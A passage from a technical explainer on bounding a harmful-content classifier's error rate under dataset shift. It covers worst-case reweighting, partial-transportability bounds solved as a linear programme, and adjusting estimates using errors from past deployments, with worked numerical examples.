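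Without a limit on the shift, the worst case may be absurd. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers a model that uses the ordering of a medical test as a sign of disease. If doctors' testing habits can change without limit, the worst case for the model is that they test every healthy patient and no sick ones. A classifier that uses user reports as a sign of harm would have a similar worst case, in which users report only harmless items. The paper limits how far each mechanism can change. Finding the worst shift by reweighting is still hard, because the search can get stuck on a shift that is bad but not the worst.

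Both methods use only source data, so neither requires target labels. But reweighting that data cannot account for attacks missing from it, so even the worst-case estimate of the error rate may be too low.

### Bounds from a causal diagram

Jalaldoust and colleagues derive bounds from assumptions about which mechanisms two populations share, without assuming how much the other mechanisms have changed. They call this partial transportability. Their simplest example has one binary feature, one binary label and an unrecorded cause that influences both. For a safety classifier, the feature might be whether the wording is technical, the label might be whether the request is harmful, and the unrecorded cause might be the writer's expertise.

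The classifier predicts the opposite of the feature. It is wrong about 11% of the time in one source population and 6% in another (the published equations imply 9.5% and 5.5%). The target shares the first population's mechanism for the label and the second population's mechanism for the feature. To bound the target error, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Replace the unrecorded causes by what they do. They set the feature to 0 or 1, and they make the label always 0, always 1, equal to the feature or opposite to it.
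2. Describe each population by the probabilities of these $2\times4=8$ combinations.
3. Require the probabilities for each source to reproduce its observed data.
4. Require the target to have the same distribution of label responses as the first source, and the same distribution of the feature as the second.
5. Among all the probabilities that satisfy these requirements, find those that give the classifier the highest target error.

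This is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting upper bound is tight, so more labels from the same sources could not lower it.

The published equations give an upper bound of 95.75% on the target error, and the same procedure gives a lower bound of 0%. If no unrecorded cause linked the feature and the label, the target error would be exactly 18.6%. The range is wide because 72% of items in the first source have a feature of 1 and a label of 0, and the data can't show whether those labels would change if the feature did. In the target, the feature is 0 for 86% of items. If the label usually stays 0 regardless of the feature, the classifier will be wrong on most of those items.

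Good performance in two source populations therefore provides almost no information about performance in the target here, even though the target takes each of its mechanisms from one of them. The analyst could get a narrower range by recording the hidden cause or limiting its influence. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks that share parameters wherever the diagram shows that populations share a mechanism. They then search for the parameters that give the highest target error.

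### Learning from past mistakes

An organisation that has moved its classifier to new settings before can measure how wrong its earlier estimates were. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) uses these past errors to correct new estimates. The method needs only past estimates, the corresponding true values from labels and the sampling error of each, so the organisation doesn't have to keep the individual items.

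Let $\hat\rho$ be the average of past estimates minus true values, and let $\hat\gamma^2$ be the variance of these differences beyond what sampling error explains. If the new estimate is $\hat\theta$ with standard error $\sigma$, the adjusted 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta-\hat\rho\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\sigma^2+\hat\gamma^2}.$$

In the language example, the adjusted FNR was 23.75%, with a standard error $\sigma$ of about 5.6 points. Suppose that earlier estimates were on average 4 points too low, and that their errors had a standard deviation $\hat\gamma$ of 5 points beyond sampling error. The corrected estimate is then 27.75%, with an interval from about 13% to 42%. Labelling more source items would reduce $\sigma$ but not $\hat\gamma$, so the interval cannot be narrower than about 20 points.

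Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues tested the method on CivilComments, treating each of 25 news sites in turn as the unlabelled target and estimating its share of toxic comments from a classifier's scores. The unadjusted 95% intervals overlapped with intervals based on human labels for 64% of the sites, and the adjusted ones did for 96%. Overlap is easier to achieve than containing the true value, so these figures overstate the coverage of both methods. The adjusted intervals were on average 1.3 times as wide as the label-based ones, compared with 0.5 times for the unadjusted ones.

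The experiment estimated the base rate. To adjust an FNR in the same way, an organisation would need reliable FNRs from several past settings, and estimating each one might take thousands of labels. With only a few past settings, $\hat\rho$ and $\hat\gamma$ are uncertain. Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues account for this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the past settings, which helps but can't provide the information that data from more settings would.

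The adjustment also treats the new setting as a random draw from the same distribution as the old ones. Its 95% guarantee is an average over such draws, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage in any particular setting. A news site with unusual readers may fit this assumption reasonably well, but attackers who study the classifier to find what it misses do not.
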